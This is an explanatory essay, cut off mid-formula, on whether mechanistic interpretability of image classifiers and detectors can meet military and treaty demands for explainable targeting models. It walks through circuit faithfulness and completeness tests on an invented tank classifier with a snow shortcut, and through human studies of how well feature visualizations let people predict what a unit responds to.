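# Whether Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision Models Can Meet Military Demands for Transparency

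## What is demanded, and how an image classifier works

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers by studying the numbers inside it as well as its inputs and outputs. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. Armed forces now use related networks in weapons. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that quadcopters in Ukraine lock onto a target with an automated tracking system and deliver a payload.

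A targeting model is a machine-learning model that detects or classifies objects in sensor images so that someone may attack them. Some soldiers, lawyers and researchers want the people responsible for a weapon that uses such a model to be able to explain how the model reaches a decision, based on its internal computation and not only its outputs. That ability is mechanistic transparency. Whether present methods can provide it for vision models is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on exactly what is demanded.

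### The official wording

The United States has written a version of the demand into policy. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires hardware and software with appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". "Explainable by" means that the personnel must be able to give the explanation themselves, not just receive one from a contractor. But "appropriate" and "relevant" can be interpreted broadly, and the requirement scales with the consequences of an unintended engagement. The directive contains no test for whether an explanation is good enough, and it leaves testable requirements for the department's AI principles to later guidance.

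Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted in his annotations to the directive that this clause was new in 2023. Scharre (2023) connected it to the rise of deep learning, whose systems often lack transparency, and to the department's AI Ethical Principles. The closest of those principles is "traceable", under which personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology through auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. A contractor who uses that principle to interpret the new clause could satisfy it with good documentation.

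The directive's wording may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank. The deadline fell on 3 September, so anyone relying on the "explainable" clause should first check that the January 2023 text is still in force.

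International rules are further off. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade, held its Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* (Yeni Şafak) reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The reported mandate contains no rule on understanding or explaining a weapon.

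The drafts behind the conference do address the matter, and they changed within a year. In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the same expert group's working draft, asked states to ensure through testing and training that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called for the return of text on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. By July those four words were in paragraph 39(c) of the draft report, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) noted with approval in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The group circulated a revised draft on 3 September and adopted its final report the next day. The adopted report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is the text to cite, because the July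 draft shows only that the experts were considering the idea.

### Paperwork, single outputs, mechanism

"Explainable" can mean at least three things here. Suppose a drone's model marks a vehicle as an armoured personnel carrier, and an investigator later asks for an explanation.

A documentation answer covers the training images, who labelled them, how the developers designed and tested the model, and what they told its operators. An explanation of the single output covers only this image. It might identify which part of the picture raised the score, or how the score would have changed if the vehicle's gun barrel had been hidden. An account of the mechanism describes the computation that leads from pixels to "armoured personnel carrier" in enough detail that a person could predict what the model would do with new images.

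Governments have mostly settled for documentation. Sullivan notes that the US-led Political Declaration on military AI of November 2023 leaves out explainability and commits its signatories only to transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. NATO named explainability as a principle in its first AI strategy, and its revised strategy keeps the principles but sets no goals for achieving explainability. Documentation and explanations of single outputs are both useful, but explaining how a model works internally is harder, and people turn to interpretability research for that.

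### For and against asking for mechanism

Uri Maoz, a cognitive neuroscientist, calls most directly for transparency in *Why having "humans in the loop" in an AI war is an illusion* (MIT Technology Review, April 2026). He argues that requiring a human to approve each strike offers little protection if that person cannot understand what the system has calculated before the shot. He calls this distance between human and system an "intention gap". To address it, he proposes research into how these systems work internally, including mechanistic interpretability, along with methods scientists developed for studying human intentions.

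Sullivan reaches a similar conclusion from the law of armed conflict. Combatants must honestly judge, on the facts available, that a target is a military one, and they must verify it. He argues that both duties are difficult for a commander who does not know what information led to the system's verdict or how the system weighed it. He makes the same argument about proportionality, the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage, but an image classifier does no such weighing. Strictly, his argument requires only the grounds of each verdict, so a good explanation of single outputs might be enough. But he also quotes a scholar for whom neural networks "are not intelligible no matter how much knowledge we possess". Interpretability researchers in effect assume that this is false. If it is true, nobody can meet the demand for mechanism, and the only remedies are simpler models or no models.

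Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), is more measured. It distinguishes predictability (whether a system does what people expect) from understandability (whether people can grasp why). It also argues that the amount of understanding needed depends on the person and the purpose, so a test engineer and a platoon commander have different needs.

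A published reply to Maoz rejects the premise, arguing that nobody expects the officer who authorises a Tomahawk cruise missile to understand its guidance algorithm. She has to know how the weapon performs, how it fails and which rules govern its use, and she answers for the decision to fire it. The reply says a commander needs error rates for each component, measured under realistic conditions and against an adversary trying to fool it. It treats explanations of a model's "reasons" as hypotheses at best. Its main example is the American strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war. A preliminary US military investigation blamed outdated intelligence about the building. If that is right, a simple check on the age of the data might have prevented the strike, while a perfect account of a vision model's internals would have made no difference.

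This reply is strong, and Directive 3000.09 partly supports it by putting realistic testing ahead of explanation. Its weak point is the phrase "conditions like those of actual use". Suppose that in all of a developer's training and test images, armoured vehicles stand on churned-up dirt and civilian trucks stand on asphalt. A model that responds to dirt will pass every test. It has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data without being the object. The measured error rate is accurate until the war moves to a city, which causes a distribution shift, a difference between the images used to study the model and those it processes in use. A more varied test would also expose the fault, but only if somebody thought of dirt. The case for studying mechanism therefore rests on the fairly narrow claim that looking inside a model can reveal dependences nobody thought to test for.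 If it can't, the reply holds. A wrong but plausible account of the mechanism may also lead people to trust a model more than its test results justify.

### From pixels to a score

An image reaches a network as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in total. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images from radar echoes, often gives one brightness value per pixel. The classifier turns these numbers into one score per class through many steps of arithmetic. Each step is simple, and anyone who has the model's weights can print out all of them, but reading the printout isn't enough to understand what the steps do together.

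A convolutional network works in layers. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

activation = max(0, Σ weight × pixel + constant)

For example, a filter might have three rows, each with the weights −1, 0, +1, and a constant of zero. Over a patch where brightness rises from 0.2 on the left to 0.9 on the right, the total is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.1. Over an even patch the total is 0, and over the reverse edge it is −2.1, which becomes 0 because it is negative. This filter responds to edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. Its output at one position is an activation, and its activations over the whole image form a channel. A unit is either a channel or a single neuron.

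The second layer runs its filters over the channels of the first, so it can combine edges into corners and textures, and later layers can combine those into larger patterns. With three-by-three filters, a unit in the second layer covers five by five pixels of the image, and deeper units cover much more. Most networks also shrink the grid in deeper layers. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, ends with a grid of 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels. It averages each channel over the grid, then computes a weighted sum of the 2,048 averages for each class. This sum is the logit, the raw score for the class.

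To turn logits into probabilities, the classifier raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Logits of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "tractor" give probabilities of 84, 11 and 4 per cent after rounding. The classifier divides 100 per cent among these three classes whatever the image shows, so it could assign most of that to "tank" when shown a school bus.

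An image classifier learns its filters from labelled images. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over many passes through the images to raise the score of the correct label. Interpretability is needed because the developers know the procedure that produced the weights but not what the weights do.

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches and converts each patch into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base version. The model adds position information to these vectors and includes one extra vector, which it eventually uses to classify the image. The vectors then pass through twelve layers, each with two parts.

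The first part consists of attention heads, twelve to a layer in the base version, which move information between patches. For every patch, a head computes three short vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares each patch's query with the keys of all the patches and converts the results into weights that add up to one. It then averages the patches' values using those weights and passes on the result. The queries and keys determine which patches a head takes information from, and the values determine what information it moves. The second part is a small network of ordinary neurons that processes each patch's vector separately.

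Every head and every small network adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The model computes its logits from the final total, which is the sum of the starting vector, 144 head outputs, 12 small-network outputs and a few constants. If a researcher holds the final rescaling step fixed, the logit for "tank" splits into one contribution from each of these pieces. Convolutional networks of the ResNet type also have residual connections, but their blocks set negative values to zero after each addition, which makes the split less clean.

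### Boxes and thresholds

A classifier gives one label to a whole picture. A targeting model more often has to find several objects, or none, so developers use an object detector. Many detectors have a convolutional network or a transformer as their body, but their final stage differs from a classifier's. It produces many candidate boxes, each with four coordinates and a score for every class. Ordinary software then discards candidates that score below a confidence threshold, and in many designs also removes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one.

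Detectors commonly convert each logit *z* to a score separately, using 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), so a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0 and a threshold of 0.3 to a logit of about −0.85. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 has the same effect as adding 0.85 to every logit. People choose the threshold and may change it between missions. Two identical networks with different thresholds can produce opposite decisions about the same vehicle, so an account of the weapon's decisions is incomplete without the threshold, which is not part of the network.

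### Why the units don't make a list

A reviewer can't work out an image classifier's mechanism simply by listing what each unit responds to, because some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A reviewer learns very little from knowing that such a unit is active.

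The leading explanation is superposition. A feature, a pattern that the network represents internally, can be a direction across many units, meaning a particular mix of their activations. A network can fit in more of these directions than it has units, as long as the features seldom occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed this by training tiny networks to compress a handful of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features were rare enough, a network with only two dimensions stored five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

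With this arrangement, the network can identify a feature that appears alone but can misidentify features that appear together. Suppose the corners are labelled A to E in order, and each feature is read by measuring how far the network's current state points in its direction. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negatives to zero leaves only A. If A and C are both present, their readings are each 0.19, while B, which lies between them, reads 0.62. The same steps then leave only B, which isn't in the image.

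Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where directions can be much closer to perpendicular and this interference is weaker. The toy result proves that superposition can happen, but it is only a well-supported guess that superposition accounts for most polysemantic units in large image models. Some units may respond to unrelated things for other reasons. In a transformer's residual stream, for instance, there is little to make features line up with single entries. Whatever the cause, a reviewer who silences one unit, which researchers call ablation, may slightly damage several features without removing any. Units may also be the wrong terms in which to describe a mechanism.

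### Why a heat map is not an answer

Developers who offer to show how a vision model decides usually present a heat map, which is the original image with the regions that mattered to the score in red. Some methods measure how much the logit would change with a small change in each pixel. Others cover parts of the image and record the drop in score. Grad-CAM, a popular method for convolutional networks, takes the channels of a late layer, weights each by its influence on the logit, adds them up and lays the result over the image.

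Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM heat maps changed, but some other kinds, including Guided Backpropagation, hardly did, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned. Later work has made the test look less decisive. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that its results depend partly on the task, and Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that randomising a network from the top layer down leaves much of its forward computation intact, which makes the test a poor way to rank methods.

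Even a heat map that passes every check of this kind shows only where the model responded, not which features it responded to. At each position of the final grid in ResNet-50 there are 2,048 activations, and Grad-CAM adds them into one number, which discards the information about which features were active. A red patch over a vehicle fits a model that responds to the gun barrel, the camouflage texture, the shadow along the vehicle's side, or a boxy outline that a delivery van also has. These models will behave differently on the next image, even though the map is the same for all of them. Heat maps can still help reveal errors, since a patch on the dirt beside the vehicle is good reason to suspect a shortcut. Attention maps from a vision transformer have the same limit because they display only the weights computed from the queries and keys. They show which patches a head took information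 from but leave out the values, which are the information it took.

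## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

A developer who has looked inside a targeting model may well report that "the model identifies tanks by their turrets and tracks". By that sentence the developer could mean any of four things, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. The model contains features that respond to turrets and to tracks (presence).
2. Its decisions on a given set of images depend on those features (dependence).
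3. Nothing else decides those images (exclusivity).
4. All of this will still be true of the images the weapon meets in use (transfer).

A reviewer should ask which one the developer means. Evidence for presence is fairly cheap, and a commander mostly needs transfer.

### An invented model

The difference is easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose three features feed the final step of a classifier, each equal to 1 when the thing is in the image and 0 when it isn't:

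score = 2·turret + 2·tracks + 3·snow − 3.5

The model labels the image a tank when the score is above 0. Snow has the largest weight because, in this story, most of the tanks in the training photographs stood in snow.

| Image | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Tank in snow | 3.5 | tank |
| Tank on bare ground | 0.5 | tank |
| Tracked tractor in snow | 1.5 | tank |
| Tracked tractor on bare ground | −1.5 | not a tank |
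| Snowy field, no vehicle | −0.5 | not a tank |

The developer's sentence is partly true of this model. The model has turret and track features, both raise the tank score, and it labels every tank correctly. But in January it labels a farmer's tractor a tank, and nobody could have predicted that error from the sentence.

### Presence and dependence

To support the claim that a model has a turret feature, a developer needs to show that some unit or direction activates strongly on images with turrets and weakly on images that are alike except for the turret. The test images must not have been used to find the feature. If grain silos produce the same activation, the claim is wrong as stated.

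A model can represent a concept without using it. Suppose the invented model also had a camouflage feature with a weight of 0. Researchers could find the feature with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from another network's activations, but the feature would have no effect on any decision. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, that real probes can also succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. They would use probes only to generate hypotheses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, also distinguish represented information from used information, and they compare this to human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts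 how people categorise what they see.

Evidence that a decision depends on a feature has to come from changing something and observing the effect. A feature is necessary for a decision if silencing it changes the decision. A set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same when everything else is silenced. For a tank on bare ground, silencing the turret feature lowers the score from 0.5 to −1.5 and changes the label, so the turret is necessary there. For a tank in snow, silencing it lowers the score from 3.5 to 1.5 and the label is still "tank", so the turret isn't necessary there. A claim of dependence therefore has to specify which images it covers. It also has to specify whether it is about the score or the label, because the score fell by 2 both times but the label changed only once.

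"Silencing" also needs a definition, because the activation must still take some value. Some researchers set it to zero and others to an average, and the choice can determine the result. If the developer sets the turret activation to its average over a test set that contains only tanks, that average is 1, so nothing changes and the turret appears unnecessary in every image.

If disabling part of a model leaves its decision unchanged, that is weak evidence that the part was unused, because other parts may have taken over. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the right one of two names to finish a sentence. They found attention heads that copy the name to the output and disabled all of them at once. The model's score margin in favour of the right name fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that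 had contributed little before replaced them.

A changed decision can also mislead. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one brain region stops the song at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden change had disrupted circuits downstream. They conclude that an intervention shows that a component matters but not what it does. If a unit detects turrets, painting the turret out of the picture should lower its activation, and pasting a turret onto a truck should raise both the activation and the tank score. The same edits would give different results for a unit that measures vehicle height.

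### Exclusivity

Most of the technical vocabulary exists to test exclusivity. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit that supposedly does the work, and F for the average score over a set of test images. To run C on its own, researchers silence everything outside it. The circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap the reviewer will accept. For Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 attention heads, F was the average lead of the right name over the wrong one. It was 3.56 for the full model and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance.

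If we treat "turret and tracks" as the circuit in the invented model and set snow to zero, every tank scores 0.5, in snow or out of it, and gets the right label. The explanation passes a sufficiency test on every tank, but it is still wrong about the model, and a test set that contains only tanks doesn't reveal the error. For a tracked tractor in snow, the circuit gives −1.5 and the model gives 1.5.

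An average can even hide errors on every image. Suppose half the test tanks stand in snow, so that the full model's average score is 2.0. If the developer silences snow by fixing it at its average of 0.5, the circuit scores 2.0 on every tank. The gap between the averages is then zero, although the circuit is off by 1.5 on every image. Sharkey and colleagues report a similar problem in practice, where circuits can match a model's average performance on a task but match individual inputs badly. An investigator who has to explain one strike needs a circuit that matches the model on that input.

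Wang and colleagues added two criteria, completeness and minimality, because testing for faithfulness alone let them miss the backup heads. A circuit is complete if, for every subset K of its parts, removing K has nearly the same effect on the circuit as on the full model, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| stays small. Minimality is needed because the full model trivially meets the other two criteria. A circuit is minimal if, for each part v, there is some K for which also removing v has a large effect, so that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

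Completeness is the most useful of these tests for a weapons reviewer. If we remove the turret from both the circuit and the invented model and show them a tank in snow, the circuit scores −1.5 and the model scores 1.5. The difference shows that something outside the circuit is raising the model's score. The test reveals this with a picture of a tank, even if nobody has thought of snow or tractors.

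Completeness is also the hardest test to run. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, even if each head counts as one part. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they tried random subsets and whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched one part at a time for subsets with large gaps, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the full model's score. Their circuit therefore fails the completeness test, though it explains most of the behaviour. A cruder circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful, so faithfulness scores couldn't distinguish the two. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) suggests testing necessity and sufficiency instead where the full test is infeasible. That is reasonable, but a developer who does so has tested a weaker claim.

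Papers define these terms differently, so a reviewer should ask for the formula along with the score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "minimality" for the share of the model's connections that the circuit includes. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), "completeness" measures how much of the behaviour remains after removing the circuit, so the best score is 0, whereas the best faithfulness score is 1. On that scale, with silenced parts set to zero and half the tanks in snow, the "turret and tracks" circuit scores 0.73 for faithfulness and 0.27 for completeness.

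All these quantities rest on sampled images. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof that for every image z in a continuous region Z,

‖f_C(z) − f_M(z)‖ ≤ δ

Here f_C(z) and f_M(z) are the outputs of the circuit and the model, and δ is the largest distance allowed between them. In a model like the invented one, this bound guarantees that the circuit and the full model give the same label only when the full model's score is more than δ from the threshold. The two outputs differ by 3 in the invented model whenever there is snow, so a bound of 3 guarantees the same label for the tank in snow, which is 3.5 from the threshold, but not for the tractor, which is 1.5 from it.

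Hadad and colleagues worked with small image networks. They built circuits the usual way, by checking samples, then tested whether the bound held over the whole region. It held for 46.5 per cent of the circuits on small colour photographs, 27.6 per cent on traffic signs, 19.2 per cent on handwritten digits and 9.5 per cent on images from a taxiing aircraft. The bound held for every circuit built with the proof method, and these circuits were only slightly larger. Each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second using samples, and they say that present verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

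### Transfer

The regions in those proofs consist of slight pixel changes around particular images, so they don't cover a change as large as a thaw. To support a claim of transfer, a developer has to repeat the tests for dependence and exclusivity on images from the conditions of use, including images where things that occur together in training appear separately, such as snow without tanks and tanks without snow. Finding one condition in which a different feature determines the decision refutes the claim.

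The invented model would fail in both directions. Suppose a tank's turret is half hidden, so that the turret feature has a value of 0.5. In snow the score is 2.5, so a winter trial would suggest that the model copes well with partial cover. On bare ground the score is −0.5, and the model misses the tank. Researchers have found real shortcuts of this general kind in radar data.

Which circuit a search finds also depends on the example images. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in convolutional and transformer image models, swapping a few example pictures for equivalent ones can change the circuit unpredictably. One circuit, for "African crocodile", at first included units that respond to birds. The paper's method reruns the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps only the parts that come up consistently. This guarantees that the circuit will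 stay the same if somebody adds, removes or replaces up to a stated number of pictures. The resulting circuits were up to 56 per cent more accurate on shifted image sets, with up to 41 per cent fewer neurons. The guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover conditions missing from the examples. If nearly every tank picture has snow in it, most pictures in the random subsets will too, and the method will keep the snow feature.

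### Whether an account can be both short and complete

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is misguided, at least as a route to full accounts of large models. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. A short account must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

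A small drone carries a model much smaller than a terabyte. The base vision transformer has about 86 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 26 million. YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a popular object detector and the sort of network that fits on a small onboard computer, has about 3.2 million. At one byte per parameter, YOLOv8n takes up 3.2 megabytes, so a one-kilobyte explanation would have to compress it by a factor of 3,200, compared with a billion for a terabyte model.

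That weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. Reading 3.2 million weights at one a second would take 37 days, and the reader would still understand nothing. Hinton's remark doesn't depend on size, since nobody has written a page of rules that finds vehicles as well as a three-megabyte network does. Circuit research also provides some evidence of the trade-off. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that smaller circuits tend to be less faithful, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that no circuit can always be faithful, complete and minimal at once.

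Two replies to the compression argument are better than the one about size. First, an explanation needn't fit in one person's head. Engineers certify aircraft with documentation that no single engineer remembers, and a test team could work with a thousand-page account of a detector. This helps less with Directive 3000.09 if the "relevant personnel" who must do the explaining include the officer who launches the drone. Second, the compression argument applies to claims of exclusivity and hardly at all to claims of dependence. "Snow adds 3 to the tank score" omits nearly everything about a model, but knowing it would have protected the farmer. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which studies and alters patterns of activity across many units. That still involves looking inside the model, so they mainly object to building a complete account from the smallest parts upward.

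### What current evidence licenses

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence into three levels: observing that two things go together, changing one and measuring the average effect, and establishing what would have happened in a particular case. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the evidence supported. In a typical case, researchers replace activations from one input with those from another (activation patching) and report that they have found "the" circuit. The experiment shows that one set of components can shift the output, but other sets might do so equally well. The judgements depend on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled terminology and don't claim that the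 findings are unreliable.

Sharkey and colleagues write more bluntly that researchers have commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions, and they ask whether a description of a component predicts the network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested their own circuit this way. The circuit works by detecting which name is repeated, so they wrote sentences that repeated both names, and the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from under 1 per cent. They admit that somebody could have thought of those sentences without the circuit. A developer with a correct account of the invented model should likewise be able to predict that it will fail on a tracked tractor in snow before anyone photographs one.

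How much evidence a reviewer needs depends on the decision she is making. Sharkey and colleagues note more generally that some goals require understanding only a narrow part of a model. To reject a targeting model, she only needs to show that it depends on the wrong thing, and a well-controlled experiment on a handful of images can establish that. To accept a model because of its mechanism, she needs evidence of exclusivity and transfer, which Hadad and colleagues have so far proved only for slight changes to individual small images.

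## Finding what single units respond to

A developer who wants to show that a targeting model contains a turret feature usually picks one unit and displays either the real photographs that activate it most or an artificial image that an algorithm generated to activate it. If every picture contains a turret, the feature's presence looks proven, but researchers who measured how much people learn from such pictures found that it is less than it appears.

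### Collecting real images

To find a channel's top-activating images, a developer runs a dataset through the network and, for each image, averages the channel's activations over the grid. She then sorts the images by this average and displays the highest few, often nine. Some developers also display the lowest nine. The method needs no tuning and works on both convolutional networks and transformers.

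This method's weakness is that certain things tend to appear together in photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images will probably show birds, so a viewer can't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. In an archive where every tank stands on churned-up dirt, a unit for tracks and a unit for dirt could have the same nine top images. Nine images are also a tiny sample, less than 0.001 per cent of the roughly one million labelled photographs in ImageNet, which most of this research uses.

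### Building an image

Supporters of feature visualization hope to avoid this problem by building an image that contains only what raises the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, set out the usual procedure, which they applied to GoogLeNet, an older convolutional classifier also known as Inception-V1:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation.
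3. Work backwards through the network to calculate, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. These numbers are the gradient.
4. Change every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat, often for thousands of steps.

In symbols, the procedure searches for the image

x* = argmax over x of [ a(x) − λ·R(x) ]

where a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, R(x) is a regularizer, meaning a penalty on images that look unnatural, and λ sets how strong the penalty is.

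The three-by-three edge filter with weights −1, 0, +1 in each row shows what the penalty does. Without it, the gradient for each pixel is just the pixel's weight, so the left column goes to black, the right column goes to white, and the middle column, whose weight is zero, keeps its starting noise. If R penalises squared differences between neighbouring pixels and λ is small, the middle column settles at mid-grey and the picture becomes a smooth ramp from black to white. This looks much better, but the filter's response doesn't depend on the middle column, so the grey comes entirely from the penalty.

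The penalty matters far more for a real network than for this filter. Olah and colleagues found that without it, the result is an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns to which the network responds strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The cause is only partly clear, but the steps that shrink the grid leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

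Each remedy also biases the image. Blurring the image at each step, or penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, removes noise but also discourages real edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step favours patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. A learned prior, a second model trained on real pictures, restricts the search to realistic images. It gives the most photographic results, but may make it unclear which parts came from the unit and which from the prior. A prior trained on photographs of tanks, for example, could produce a convincing tank for a unit that responds to any boxy outline.

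A single optimized image may also show only one of the things a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose visualization looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. They then optimized several images together, with an added term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. Real photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. For another unit, the same method produced images of cats, foxes and cars, so that unit is polysemantic. The added term can also introduce features unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

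The settings also matter. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel applied the method to other networks, they found that the best settings could differ even between two units in the same layer. One batch of images took between two and 90 minutes on a graphics card. They abandoned the method for vision transformers because the standard procedure produced incoherent images, and a published adaptation worked only by adding so much noise that they considered it a random search. A developer who presents optimized images from a transformer should therefore explain how she made them.

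### What people can predict from the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether example images help people predict activations inside GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, would strongly activate the channel. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

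With synthetic reference images, the ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time. With real photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, they reached 92 per cent and answered faster. With no reference images, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72 per cent correct for synthetic images and 91 per cent for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, so a reviewer can't count on her training to help her interpret the images. Units that the researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret did only slightly better than random ones, which somewhat eases the concern that published examples are unrepresentative.

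Borowski and colleagues say they designed the test to be as easy as possible. Participants could pick between the two extremes of a unit's range without knowing which part of the photograph mattered. A follow-up paper, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), tested directly whether they knew which part mattered. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a dull-coloured square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more.

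People who saw no reference images were right 60 per cent of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 67 per cent, and other reference images, including real photographs, raised it to between 66 and 67 per cent. A simple rule that ignores the unit, such as choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden, scored 63 per cent. Two of the researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers. The squares were all the same size, so they sometimes covered the important part imprecisely, and a finer test might give better results.

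*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the gain in correct predictions over having no explanation. By that measure, the synthetic images improved predictions by about 30 percentage points in the easy test and 7 in the covering test. A reviewer needs something like the covering test because she wants to know what would happen if the turret were hidden.

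### Harder questions and newer models

The third study in this series, by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, used the easy test on nine networks. They ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a modern convolutional network with 89 million, and included vision transformers and models trained on 400 million images. More than 1,900 people answered questions about 767 units. With real photographs as references, they were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model. Assuming that people either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it about 60 per cent of the time.

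None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the latest designs did somewhat worse. The study was designed to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed a small improvement. Still, a buyer can't assume that a larger or more accurate model will have units that are easier to understand.

The researchers then made the questions slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which is still near the top of its range. Accuracy fell sharply with real reference images and nearly to chance with synthetic ones. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. This is the most important result for a weapon, because a vehicle half behind a wall or at an odd angle may well produce a moderate activation, and the reference pictures give people little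 idea what a unit does at that level.

Human tests are too expensive for whole networks. The same researchers estimated about 25,000 dollars for GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model that scores how similar two images look to people. For each new photograph q, they compute

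Δ(q) = average similarity to the high-activation images − average similarity to the low-activation images

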